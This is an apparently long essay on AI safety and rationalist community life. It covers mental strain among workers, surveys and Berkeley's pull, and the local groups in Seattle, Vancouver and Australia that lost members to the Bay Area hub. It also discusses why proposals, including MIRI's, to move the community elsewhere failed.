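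For many people, one fellowship leads to another temporary position. A commenter in a 2026 EA Forum discussion collected figures from several programmes. Their organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places that year, about twice the number of full-time jobs in the 2025 estimate, although many places are short or part-time. Among 647 former fellows of nine programmes, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and 4 to 7% more recently. It also followed up with 18 people five months after they finished an extension of the programme. About six were doing independent research, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

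*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the projects of the first Generator cohort, in summer 2026. Many concerned who gets into the field and how. One resident was building a shared directory of people who have applied to AI safety programmes and jobs. With the applicants' consent, organisations would pool information about them that they now pass around through personal referrals and spreadsheets. The directory could help a strong applicant in Melbourne who has never met anyone at these organisations. Depending on what the organisations share, it could also mean that one lukewarm assessment follows someone from employer to employer. Two other residents were preparing to take 15 technical workers to Washington, another hub, for eight days to explore careers in policy.

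### One resident's summer

A member of the Generator cohort who spent the summer at Constellation wrote that people who enter the field in the Bay Area can easily work, live and eat lunch with AI safety people, go to an AI safety event in the evening, and spend the weekend with friends from the field.

The writer liked being around people who understood the work, which made collaboration easier and an unusual career much less lonely. The writer also thought a lot of valuable work probably happens because the people involved are so close to one another.

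But the summer had changed whom the writer talked to, what they talked about and which career choices seemed reasonable. A colleague was unhappy to find that he had picked up the gestures and speech rhythms of people around him so clearly that someone else could tell who had influenced him. People copy their friends everywhere, and the writer was mostly glad of their own changes, but they wanted to remember that their sense of what was normal had shifted. This before-and-after comparison is useful evidence about the effects of place, but it is one person's self-report from three months in an unusually intense programme.

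Another resident burned out quickly. They had arrived well connected in AI safety and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in it. Instead, they moved back towards a more conventional career and cut down on AI safety work they had been doing before. The writer didn't think the workload alone explained this. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and in Berkeley the subject came up at lunch, at home with housemates who worked on AI, and when they went out in the evening.

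Some of the other residents felt isolated even though many people around them shared their concerns. The writer pointed out that programmes count applications, completed fellowships and job placements, so a person can look like a success while in a badly managed job in a city they hate, and the placement still counts if they leave after six months.

The writer planned to spend the autumn supervising interviews with AI safety workers and, where possible, their relatives, partners and old friends, who knew the workers before they entered the field and may have noticed changes that colleagues can't see. The writer was prepared to find that most relationships were fine and that the company of other AI safety people was overwhelmingly helpful.

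### Greenberg's survey

Spencer Greenberg runs Clearer Thinking, which makes self-improvement tools. In 2026 his team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes that EAs consider high-impact. He discussed the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His interviewer, Rodriguez, said about 80 people responded, though the number who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

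Respondents chose from a list of psychological challenges, and the median person chose six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by impostor syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness or isolation (32%) or relationship difficulties connected to their work (28%). About half (52%) said the challenges harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

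Clearer Thinking had posted an open call on the EA Forum for what appears to be the same survey. The survey was anonymous, took between 5 and 15 minutes, and was open to people who no longer did such work. Clearer Thinking described it as a survey about psychological challenges, so people who had struggled had more reason to respond. Even with a random sample of 80, the burnout figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

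We can learn little about Berkeley from the survey. The call didn't mention location, and Greenberg gave no results by city or by cause, so a global health worker in Nairobi and an AI safety researcher at Constellation would count the same.

A couple of respondents objected that the survey gave them no way to say the work had improved their mental health. One said that doing something about the problem had largely cured their sense of hopelessness. The EA Survey did offer that answer, and more members chose it than reported harm. The two surveys' results don't necessarily conflict, since a person can feel guilty about taking Sunday off and still be happier than before they found the work.

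### A comparison with universities

The commenter who collected the fellowship figures doubted that AI safety was unusually hard on people. They used an AI model to help compare Greenberg's results with studies of PhD students and postdocs.

| Challenge | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
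| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students often had impostor thoughts |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns |

Each row of the table compares answers to different questions. Ranking work–life balance among your main concerns isn't the same as being unable to stop thinking about work, and ticking "loneliness" on a list is much easier than scoring as severely lonely on a scale. The table does show that strain is common among ambitious young researchers who have never worked on extinction risks.

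The academics seem worse off on clinical measures. Greenberg found that very few of his respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. The commenter cited research that found clinically significant symptoms of anxiety in 17% of PhD students and of depression in 24%. The thresholds may differ, but Greenberg's respondents seem to suffer more from guilt and an inability to rest than from either disorder.

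The commenter suspected that people in AI safety blame their distress on the importance of their work because it is flattering to do so. Long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers could produce much of the same distress. Another participant objected that early-career academics have poor pay and no job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. The commenter replied with the fellowship figures. Astra pays better than most PhD programmes, but someone who has to apply for a new position every few months is even less secure than a postdoc with a two-year contract, so the commenter has the stronger argument on job security.

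### Is it the place, the stakes, youth or management?

Greenberg lives in New York, where people talk about AI a lot less. On visits to the Bay Area, he has been shocked that he couldn't have a single conversation about anything else, even at social events. He thinks this can feel oppressive. Many survey respondents advised newcomers to keep a life outside the work and friends outside the community.

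Living far from other members can also be lonely. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* found that loneliness was common among 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to. A commenter with an ordinary job in Philadelphia wrote that thinking about AI safety outside the Bay Area could drive you a bit crazy, because so few people around you understood or supported it. The same person thought the Bay Area had enough AI safety people to fill sports teams and suggested that someone fund a few. Living in Berkeley probably makes people with unusual worries less lonely but also makes it harder for them to stop thinking about those worries for an evening.

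The seriousness of the work would cause some strain anywhere. A senior programme manager told the Generator writer that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the stakes make it hard to justify stopping. One survey respondent wrote that the feeling of "I did enough today" almost never comes.

Elliot Callender, a protest organiser at the San Francisco picnic that Marketplace attended, applies the same reasoning when he crosses the road. He walks out in front of oncoming cars because he thinks saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of a collision. Assuming a collision would kill him and only the amount of time he has matters, this is worthwhile only if he expects to live less than about 32 more years. He admitted that he wouldn't do it if he had a lot more time left.

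If the stakes were the main reason for the strain, people who work on factory farming should report it at similar rates, wherever they live. Greenberg could check this if his data record which cause each respondent works on. The stakes also bring people into the field and keep them working, so it may be hard to reduce the strain without losing some of the commitment, as another commenter argued.

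Living in a hub can lead people to compete over how committed they are, because those who share an office, meals and a house with colleagues are seen by them all day. Greenberg thinks some people compete over who can push themselves hardest because they expect the community to admire it, even past the point where anyone does. Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, admitted that part of her wants people to think she works hard.

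Many people in the field are also young and may enter it before they know how much work they can sustain or how much of their identity to tie to a career. PhD students are young too and report many of the same problems, so youth could help explain the problems in both groups.

Poor management adds to the strain. Several Generator residents were surprised that more senior people gave unclear instructions or forgot tasks that weren't urgent. The Generator writer wondered whether people in a field devoted to emergencies value crisis response over follow-through on ordinary work. Another resident, Joe Hajj, interviewed more than ten AI safety managers and found that new managers typically get no training, so he was testing a series of workshops. Better managers could prevent some burnout and departures, but they would do less for people who lose sleep over human extinction.

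The stakes and insecure early careers seem to explain more of the strain than Berkeley does. PhD students with insecure careers report similar problems without living in an AI safety hub, and the stakes help explain why guilt and trouble switching off are so common. Berkeley probably makes things worse for people who already struggle to leave work behind, but the evidence for that is a colleague's account of one such resident who burned out and the impressions of a visitor from New York. Clearer Thinking could get better evidence by asking respondents where they live.

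Survey respondents who had tried therapy, medication, or talking to friends and family were especially likely to say these were among the things that helped most. One directory lists about 80 therapists and coaches for EAs. But a coach who had worked with EAs for almost five years had received only about a dozen enquiries from them outside conferences, and an AI safety worker who had looked for a therapist hadn't found the lists very useful.

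### Attention from outside

Reporters have become much more interested in the Berkeley scene. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal described young people leaving careers to join Bay Area think tanks, nonprofits and protest groups that oppose the AI boom (quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*). After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Lichtenberg (2026) asked in Fortune's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning had spread so widely when many earlier ones hadn't.

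The Wall Street Journal also wrote about Constellation, and the Spanish technology site Xataka relayed its article under the label "the doomers' coworking space". Xataka presented the office as the headquarters of a network that had shaped Anthropic's culture and the debate over AI regulation. It noted that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment leader who publicly agreed with Coxon, had worked at MIRI, and joked that it was all in the family. Readers would get little sense that Constellation also hosts government staff and employees of several competing companies.

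Politicians and journalists have also been coming to Berkeley. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Eli Pariser (2026), who works on online communities, described an autumn conference that brought them together with AI researchers, company executives, funders and activists. He guessed that the median age of the researchers and company staff was about 30. He found people warm and talkative, with fear "bordering on panic" just below the surface.

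Greenberg and Rodriguez recorded their conversation in June, so the events of September can't have caused the strain reported in the survey. If Clearer Thinking repeated the survey this winter, it might learn whether public attention had relieved people who felt that nobody was listening, or had given them more news to check late at night.

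## Members outside the hubs: Seattle, Australia and New Zealand

Most members live far from any office like Constellation, and the hubs affect them mainly by drawing away their friends and organisers. Rationalists argued about this in 2017 and 2018, when organisers in several cities said they were losing their best people to Berkeley faster than they could replace them.

### The complaint against Berkeley

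The argument began with *The Craft is Not The Community* (Constantin, 2017), an essay that described Berkeley's rationalist community as a haven for people who don't fit in elsewhere. Constantin thought its members were good at looking after one another but bad at projects aimed at the outside world.

In *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017), Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer in New York, wrote that many of the best members were "hollowing out and devastating their local communities" to join a group in Berkeley that was losing its sense of mission. He thought they felt comfortable doing so because they believed local groups existed to send their best people there.

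In *Humans need places* (April 2018), Hoffman asked readers to support a new community centre in Berkeley that CEA had declined to fund. He argued that anyone who helps recruit people into a community must also help take care of them once they arrive. Otherwise, he wrote, the community would pull people in and burn them out.

Evan Gaensbauer, an organiser in Vancouver, replied to both men in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018). He wrote that Hoffman's plea could sound unconvincing to rationalists elsewhere, because many felt that Berkeley had already used up whole local groups in the same way.

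Seattle was one of Gaensbauer's main examples of a community that lost members to Berkeley. In 2015 a member there started a reading group for the Sequences, the Yudkowsky essays on which LessWrong was built. Then AI safety became a mainstream concern, and the Berkeley organisations received money and wanted more people. In less than two years, Seattle's rationalists lost at least half a dozen members, including some organisers. Gaensbauer wrote that the reading group stopped meeting regularly for over a year, and that the city's rationalists and EAs effectively merged to survive. By 2018 they were thriving again, though people were still trickling away to Berkeley.

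The reading group's founder disputed part of this. They had left Seattle in late 2016 and handed the group to others, and as far as they knew it had never had a significant break. Gaensbauer edited his post in response, but it still describes the gap. People do seem to have left for Berkeley, as the founder agreed, but the founder said Seattle still had an active community and several group houses. A comment under Hoffman's essay supports this by mentioning that Seattle members were paying for spare rooms in a group house for anyone in the community to use. It is therefore doubtful that the community collapsed.

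Seattle's low satisfaction and engagement in the 2020 EA Survey are also hard to interpret. The most committed residents may have moved away. But many respondents worked for ordinary companies and may have had less to do with the movement.

### How departures lead to more departures

Someone who runs a local group learns to recruit people, organise events and explain the ideas, and growing organisations in a hub want to hire people with those skills. After the organiser leaves for such a job, the group meets less often and its members have fewer friends in town, which gives the next capable person less reason to stay.

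Suppose a group in Portland has four organisers and trains one more each year. If organisations in a hub hire one a year, the group stays at four. If they hire two a year, the group has only two left after two years. If those two can't manage weekly meetings, newcomers stop coming and the group trains nobody. When the hub hires those two as well, the group has no organisers left. The hub has gained six people in three years and will get no more from Portland. If it had hired one a year, it would have gained seven by the seventh year.

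Gaensbauer similarly argued that even people who saw local groups purely as recruitment centres for Berkeley should want them to survive, because Berkeley also lost members and had to replace them. If enough groups failed at once, Berkeley might not be able to replace the members it lost. In the comments on his post, he said such a collapse looked quite unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The fear of losing people can weaken a group before anyone leaves. Mowshowitz said that most of the leading rationalists who had started in New York were now in Berkeley, and the New York group had collapsed and taken years to recover. He would have worked to build it up, but he didn't know how to stop people in Berkeley from recruiting whoever he attracted. They kept trying to recruit him and his wife, too. Another New Yorker, who hosted the meetups at home, couldn't recommend that people put a lot into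 the rationalist community unless they wanted to move to Berkeley, because repeatedly losing friends was so hard.

A third New Yorker thought this was too pessimistic. They said organising had quick benefits because it made next Tuesday's meetup better. Their wife and several of their best friends had moved to New York from the Bay Area, and the New Yorker asked whether people in the Bay Area should complain about that.

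These accounts come from people who cared enough to write about their groups, and none includes attendance records. But they agree that organising is worth more to people who expect their friends to stay, so a group can shrink partly because its members expect it to.

### Vancouver, where few people could leave

Vancouver is about 120 miles north of Seattle, in Canada. Canadians found it hard to get permanent residence in the United States, so fewer of Vancouver's rationalists moved to Berkeley. Comparing the two cities can help separate the effect of losing members to Berkeley from the effect of knowing about the community there.

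In 2013 a couple of members of Vancouver's rationalist group lived in the Bay Area for several months and came home with wonderful stories. Others came back just as excited from workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality. The excitement turned into depression because they agreed that nothing like it was possible in Vancouver. The group suffered even though everyone still lived in the city. Many members spent their time with local EA organisations instead, and the rest lost touch with the rationalists.

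Gaensbauer wrote that the Vancouver community recovered once its members stopped comparing themselves with Berkeley and worked on their own group. He asked people when they were free and what they wanted to do, then arranged several small meetups for those whose answers matched. He also used the group's Facebook page to help members find housemates, and within months the city had two more shared houses.

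One person told Gaensbauer that the slump after a workshop happened in Berkeley too, and that the thriving community he envisioned there didn't exist outside the workshops. He largely accepted this. Visitors to Berkeley usually came for workshops, reunions and conferences, so they compared its most exciting weekends with ordinary evenings at home. Some of the harm in Vancouver therefore came from a mistaken idea of Berkeley, which is much easier to correct than a shortage of jobs.

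### Is it a local group's job to supply the hubs?

Some organisers count a member's departure as a success. One wrote on the EA Forum that groups outside the hubs create a lot of value they never see, because members who move away for EA jobs often lose contact. Someone who stays and helps with the group can so feel like a greater success, even if the person who left does more good. An organiser in Hungary was less worried than most about losing people, and thought they should decide for themselves whether to move.

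For the same reason, a reader of Gaensbauer's 2018 post objected to calling such moves "raiding". The reader thought a technical AI researcher in Japan could probably do more by joining an existing team than by trying to start one at home, and most existing teams were in the Bay Area. But the reader suspected that the gains shrank as more people arrived, and that someone who wasn't going to work on AI and wouldn't get much time with the people everyone wanted to meet might do better to stay and build up the community in another city.

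University groups cope with departures more easily than city groups do. People expect Yale graduates to leave New Haven, and new students arrive every autumn. A city group has no yearly intake, so its organisers have to find each replacement themselves.

By July 2022 Gaensbauer had changed his mind about much of what he had written. In *Changes in Community Dynamics*, he said that rationalists elsewhere seemed to resent Berkeley less, and that EA, which was larger and growing faster, now probably drove most of the migration to the Bay Area. He still thought that, other things being equal, both communities would be sturdier if they were more spread out. But AI development was so concentrated in the Bay Area, and alignment so urgent, that the drawbacks of reorganising the communities seemed too great. He was less confident of this than many others. He had also stopped organising rationalist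 groups a few years earlier, so he had less direct knowledge than in 2018.

He didn't retract his account of Seattle, and he still feared that organisers would leave faster than groups could replace them. EA organisations in the hubs were increasingly likely to hire successful organisers. CEA even advertised its community-building grants by telling potential applicants that many former grantees had gone on to other organisations in the movement. It had also begun helping important city and national groups survive changes of leader.

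A reader in Philadelphia wasn't sure how much harm the departures did. The reader had argued that some ambitious people should stay where they were, so that someone in Minneapolis who failed a university entrance exam would have support nearby. But at local meetups they kept meeting people who thought trying to fix problems was pointless because free will didn't exist, and they had begun to doubt that staying helped such people much. A friend who used to live in the Bay Area had warned that many of the projects there were "kinda dumb", so moving might not have helped either.

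Moving makes sense for a specialist whose job exists in only three or four cities. The case for moving is weaker for organisers, who might send several recruits to a hub if they stayed where they are. Even when a move does a lot of good, the person's old friends lose someone they relied on.

### AI safety workers in Australia and New Zealand

Melbourne also lost people to the Bay Area. Gaensbauer said its rationalist community had been second only to the Bay Area's, with successful EA charities, start-ups and shared houses, until a whole generation left at once. He thought Melbourne was lucky to have recovered. Helen Toner, an Australian who later joined OpenAI's board, had told him she was uneasy about the departures.

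A few years later, the main support for people interested in AI safety in the region was AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, a very small organisation. Kyriacos (2025) writes in a funding appeal that until April 2024 he and a colleague ran it in less than ten hours a week between them. He became its full-time director that May, and the same year he tried to find out what was holding people back.

He interviewed 35 people for about an hour each. From their answers he listed 15 barriers and two signs of poor mental health, then asked people to rate them in a survey. Of the 37 who responded, 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Three did or wanted to do movement building, and the rest did or wanted to do technical work or governance and policy. Respondents rated each barrier from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), with 3 meaning moderately.

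| Barrier | Everyone | Technical (21) | Governance (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few well-paid local jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Unsure how much they need to learn | 2.72 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Making and following a career plan | 2.56 | 2.50 | 2.69 |
| Few good local training programmes | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Understanding how funding works | 2.47 | 2.30 | 2.69 |
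| Unsure where their skills would be useful | 2.36 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| Weak local networks | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.54 |
| Lack of money | 2.24 | 1.90 | 2.92 |
| Unsure what paid jobs exist | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| Lack of good feedback | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.06 | 2.10 | 1.69 |
| Keeping up with opportunities | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Finding career advice | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.77 |
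| Unsure how to help the local movement | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.38 |

The order is only approximate. Kyriacos didn't publish how much the answers varied, but if the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, each average for the whole group has a margin of error of about half a point. Jobs and mentorship are clearly worse problems than career advice, but the survey can't show whether jobs or mentorship is worse.

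### Which barriers come from distance?

Distance most obviously explains the shortages of local jobs, training and contacts, three barriers that average 2.6. The 11 barriers not described as local average 2.3, so they trouble people almost as much. Someone in Berkeley can also be unsure how much machine learning to study or which funder to approach. Distance partly explains the shortage of mentors, since experienced researchers are scarce everywhere but a beginner in Berkeley may meet one informally.

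Members around the world reported similar problems in the 2019 EA Survey. Besides having no close friends in EA, the most common barriers to getting more involved were a lack of suitable jobs (29%) and the difficulty of getting an EA job (23%). A commenter on the Australian results pointed out the resemblance, which suggests that many of these problems aren't specific to Australia. But most EAs live outside the hubs, so the worldwide figures don't show how common these problems are in Berkeley.

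A lack of feedback held back technical people much more than governance people, and that gap is probably too large to be chance. A shortage of local jobs held back governance people more. That gap could easily be chance, but it would make sense. Some policy jobs in Washington require American citizenship, so an Australian who wants to work in government mostly needs the Australian government to be hiring. Australia had no AI safety institute when Kyriacos ran his survey. Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* reports that the government announced one on 25 November 2025 and expected it to start work early in 2026. People in governance might therefore see the shortage of jobs as a slightly smaller obstacle now.

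Of the 36 people who answered the question on loneliness, 24 said they sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, and another two said they always did, for a total of 72%. In Greenberg's survey, 32% ticked a box for loneliness or isolation. If only people who felt lonely often or always would have ticked that box, the comparable figure for Australia and New Zealand is 39%, which is not much higher.

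Low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure were even more common. Thirty of the 36 felt them at least sometimes, and half did so often or always. Living far from a hub may contribute, but so does looking for work in a field with few openings, as most of these respondents were doing. Separate results for people who already had AI safety jobs would help show how much the search for work matters, but Kyriacos didn't publish them. The survey also missed anyone who had moved to San Francisco because of the lack of local jobs.

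One commenter had spent about three years in places with little or no EA community. They found online contact far worse than meeting people, but much better than nothing. A video call about once a month with the same few people helped most, though time zones made it hard to arrange. Another commenter hadn't expected so many people to answer "often" or "always" to the questions on loneliness and self-doubt. Kyriacos replied that many of his interviews had "a tinge of sadness", which was one reason he was exploring shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne.

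### Keeping organisers in the region

Australia can lose an organiser to a lack of funding as well as to a move to Berkeley. In his appeal, Kyriacos wrote that he was the organisation's only employee, that his grant would run out in May 2025, and that without about $121,000 for another year the organisation would have to rely on volunteers. He was the only earner in a family of three and said that a salary below about $96,000 would put him under considerable pressure to return to the private sector. Over nine months, his meetups in six cities had brought in more than 350 people for about $3,600 in food, drink and marketing. That figure excludes his salary, on which the events depended heavily.

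By early 2026 Kyriacos had moved to another project in the region, according to a recruitment notice from the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA). TARA is a 14-week, part-time course that he started while running the earlier organisation. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* says the course is for people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for months to take a full-time fellowship overseas. Participants meet in their own cities, and a teaching assistant joins them online.

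*Zac Broeren's Quick Takes* reports that nine of the 15 graduates TARA tracked from 2025 got a fellowship or an AI safety job within a year. It doesn't say how many had to move. Many fellowships take place in Berkeley or London, so a course for people who can't leave home may still help some of them move later.

The volunteers who run the Sydney AI Safety Space, a shared office, told funders in 2026 that their members might leave for other hubs, mainly San Francisco. They thought this was less likely than a year earlier, because membership had grown.

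### Latter-day Saints outside Utah

Two people have compared members outside the hubs with Latter-day Saints outside Utah, and they drew opposite conclusions. Under Gaensbauer's 2018 post, a commenter guessed that being a rationalist outside Berkeley felt like being a Mormon outside Utah a century earlier. The commenter considered this an unhappy position but thought that young movements usually have to gather in one place before they can spread without breaking apart.

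The other comparison came up in the 2022 argument about moving American EA's centre to the East Coast. Someone who had lived in Utah for many years said that church members outside the state often feel very isolated and tend to become inactive. This person thought EA didn't need a central hub like Utah and wanted it to spread across the country.

Neither commenter gave figures. Most Latter-day Saints now live outside Utah, and the church can keep many of them because it gives them a congregation with weekly services and jobs to do. A family that moves to Ohio has somewhere to go on its first Sunday. A rationalist meetup may depend on one person's flat and free evenings, so if that person moves to Berkeley, the others may have nowhere to meet.

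### What people avoid by staying away

Small groups have less competition for invitations, because a host can invite everyone in a group of 15. In the 2018 discussion, a member of a LessWrong group elsewhere said that Berkeley's size seemed to cause struggles over status that they didn't see at home. A Berkeley organiser replied that it was usually hard to get people to come to events at all. Another resident pointed out that much of the competition was invisible, because the host of a party might invite 50 to 100 of the 200 or so people in the area.

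Important people outside the field can also be easier to reach. As a test, Kyriacos emailed 21 Australian politicians and got meetings with four.

Living outside a hub mostly replaces one set of problems with another. People elsewhere face less competition for invitations and have more evenings without talk of AI, but they are more likely to lose the friends who share their concerns. They still face self-doubt and a shortage of jobs. Living elsewhere may suit a software engineer in Melbourne with a family and plenty of other friends, but it probably won't suit a 23-year-old who wants to become an alignment researcher and knows nobody else in the field.

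## Proposals to leave the Bay Area and why they failed

Organisers elsewhere complained that they were losing friends to Berkeley. Many people in Berkeley complained about the rents, the wildfires and the crime, and some wanted the whole community to move.

Proposals to leave the Bay Area had their best chance during the pandemic. In 2020 a Berkeley rationalist noticed that most of the group houses they knew had moved or dissolved and that people could work from anywhere, and asked on LessWrong where everyone should go. According to the post, people had been recommending a better "Location X" ever since the first rationalists settled in Berkeley, but nobody agreed on where it was. Suggestions had included New York, Prague, Australia, a castle, a private island and the place the person making the suggestion came from.

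### What people wanted from a new home

The writer began with possible dealbreakers. Members had to be able to live in a new location legally for years, get by in English and express unpopular ideas safely. The location also needed roads, water and hospitals, which counted against private islands. The writer then considered rent, walkability, crime, schools and weather. Many American towns forbid unrelated adults to share a home, which would make most group houses illegal.

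A MIRI employee listed the factors the institute was considering, including air quality, reliable electricity, daylight and the risk of a sudden disaster such as a nuclear attack. In 2022, several EAs published criteria for EA hubs. They gave the most weight to having like-minded people nearby, but also considered access to governments, company law and time zones. They suggested 21 places, including the Bay Area, Lagos and Tübingen, a small German university city where two of the EAs lived.

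One Berkeley couple was considering moving to Columbus or Louisville, partly because relatives nearby would provide a lot of free childcare. To compete with that, a rationalist hub would need something similar, such as parents taking turns watching one another's children.

Another resident felt they could talk only to rationalists, because Berkeley's left-wing politics made them keep their opinions to themselves around everyone else. Someone else found good company among the university's students, programmers and start-up founders. If the first resident's experience is common, the surrounding city makes members more dependent on the community, and moving could help them make more friends outside it.

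One participant offered $100,000 towards a remote settlement in Wyoming's smallest county, which has about 2,000 people. Others pointed out that anyone with an unusual hobby would have to drive for hours to find others who shared it. In a small town with little besides other rationalists, newcomers also couldn't try the community out gradually, or drift away without moving away.

### Why a better city can stay empty

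A group may be unable to move even if its members agree on where to go. Suppose a hundred people live in city A, and each gains 1 unit of benefit for every colleague in the same city. City B is otherwise better by 20 units for each person, but each loses 10 units by moving.

| People who move to B | Units for each mover | Units for each person who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 99 |
| 1 | 10 | 98 |
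| 30 | 39 | 69 |
| 46 | 55 | 53 |
| 90 | 99 | 9 |
| 100 | 109 | – |

Someone who moves alone drops from 99 units to 10. If everyone moves, each person gains 10 units. A person is better off moving only if at least 45 others also move. With exactly 45 others moving, a mover gets 55 units and would have got 54 by staying.

But at that point everyone is much worse off than before. Movers do better than their original 99 only if at least 91 people go. If the move stalls at 50 people, each mover loses 40 units, while a complete move would have gained them 10, so moving is a good bet only for someone more than 80% sure that everyone will come. Disagreement about Location X is just as harmful, because if half the group goes to B and half to an equally pleasant city C, everyone ends up with 59.

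One participant in the 2020 debate suggested an assurance contract, in which nobody has to move until enough people have signed. The model was the Free State Project, which got 20,000 libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire, though many never went. The participant proposed consulting MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and CEA, holding a vote on the location, and perhaps setting the threshold at 50 signatures.

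In the example, a contract committing 50 people to leave would work, because the other 50 would then do better by following. Several organisations with 50 staff between them could get the same result by committing together. But if ten people can't leave because of a visa, a mortgage or a partner's job, the other 90 only break even, and the ten are left with almost nobody. The participant who proposed the contract expected to stay in Berkeley because they were attached to a group house.

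The example assumes that the hundredth colleague is worth as much as the first. If any 30 colleagues were enough, a group of 31 could leave and gain 10 units each without making the others worse off. Another participant argued for a second hub instead of a replacement, with something like this in mind. A second hub could form without a consensus if there were enough people in one other city, ideally people for whom Berkeley was a bad fit.

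About six weeks after starting the debate, the same writer published a follow-up, *Location Discussion Takeaways*. They had made a public spreadsheet of places and criteria, with nearly 1,500 cells, and asked readers to help fill it in. They estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic, based on about 38 group houses with five people each and a guess that half the community lived in them.

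The writer recommended staying in the Bay Area because a move might destroy the in-person community. They favoured Boston if California became hostile to technology companies or its fire seasons grew much longer, and Oxford if people had to leave the country. The advice is more persuasive because the writer disliked living in the Bay Area more than most people did, and would have moved everyone to Oxford if they could do it by magic.

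Oliver Habryka suspected that without Berkeley the rationalist community would hardly exist. *Location Discussion Takeaways* leaves this open, since local groups might have been stronger if they hadn't lost people to Berkeley. A reader who had helped revive LessWrong said he laid the groundwork while living in Austin. But he recruited Habryka to the project after moving to the Bay Area, and having the people whose support they needed in the same city made the work much easier.

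### MIRI looks for somewhere quieter

MIRI was the organisation most likely to leave. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that many of MIRI's researchers spent the pandemic living and working in small groups in fairly rural areas. They found surprisingly large benefits. Research felt faster, and daily life had some of the energy of a research retreat. MIRI was also worried about the housing crisis, poor local government and aspects of Bay Area culture.

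The researchers' reports are weak evidence that rural places improve research, because the groups had also gained live-in colleagues and lost most of their visitors, and the arrangement was new. The biggest result of their faster work was a decision to give up on the institute's main research programme, which may have been wise but is hard to count as output. MIRI also expected to spend roughly $600,000 more than it had originally estimated, mostly because of relocating staff and taking precautions against Covid.

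By May 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favoured two possible new locations: Bellingham, a small city in Washington State near the Canadian border, and Peekskill, about an hour by train from New York. Bensinger (2021) invited comments from the community in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* and got more than 160.

An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, worried that both places were too far from major cities for MIRI to hire good people. Someone else added that a researcher's partner would struggle to find work there. People who had lived outside New York warned that when the trip to Grand Central took an hour, the whole trip to their destination took up to two and a half.

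The most personal objections to Bellingham were about its winters. One person in the planned move suffers badly from winter depression and saw a 40% chance of leaving after a year or two. They had mostly kept quiet because they thought they were the only one affected and didn't want to complicate the decision. Habryka said he would probably pay twice his rent to keep the Bay Area's weather, which for him would cancel out the savings from living almost anywhere else.

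In late June Blake Borgeson, a MIRI board member, announced in the same discussion that the institute would stay in the Bay Area unless it found a new reason to leave. It had become less certain of its strategy and didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. Bellingham had also come to seem too isolated and dark, and the Peekskill area had some of the country's highest rates of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. MIRI planned to let more staff work from other places.

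Borgeson publicly gave uncertainty about strategy as the main reason for not choosing Bellingham, though its isolation also counted against it. A year later an EA Forum commenter remembered it differently, saying that MIRI had quietly dropped Bellingham because the established community was too important. The outcome had been uncertain beforehand. *Grading My 2021 Predictions* lists forecasts from April 2021 in which a rationalist blogger in the Bay Area put the chance of MIRI relocating that year at 60%, split equally between Washington State, New England and anywhere else.

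Even if MIRI had left, the community probably wouldn't have followed. According to the 2020 debate, its writer and some housemates went through the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow the institute to rural New Hampshire, an earlier candidate for the move.

The example shows why a large employer can't easily get a community to move. If an employer moves 30 of the hundred people to B, each gets 39 units, while an employee who resigns and stays gets 70, so employees would move only if the job was worth more than 31 units to them. Nobody else would follow, because they would get 40 units by moving and 69 by staying. An employer with 46 of the hundred could get everyone else to follow, but MIRI employed only a small part of its community.

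80,000 Hours did leave the Bay Area in 2019, as Ruby notes, but it returned to a country where many EAs already lived, so its staff didn't need anyone to follow them.

### New projects on the East Coast

A more modest proposal, posted on the EA Forum in 2022, was to centre American EA on the East Coast, between Boston and Washington. Existing Bay Area organisations could stay, especially if they worked on AI safety, but new organisations, programmes and events would start in the East. The writer was about 70% sure of the proposal.

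The main argument for moving east was recruitment. By the proposal's count, the East had ten highly ranked universities and the Bay Area had two. Boston and Baltimore were strong in research on preventing pandemics, New York in animal welfare, and Washington in policy. Flights from London took about eight hours instead of eleven. The writer also thought distance from Silicon Valley would help EA's reputation with people who saw the movement as a billionaires' pet project.

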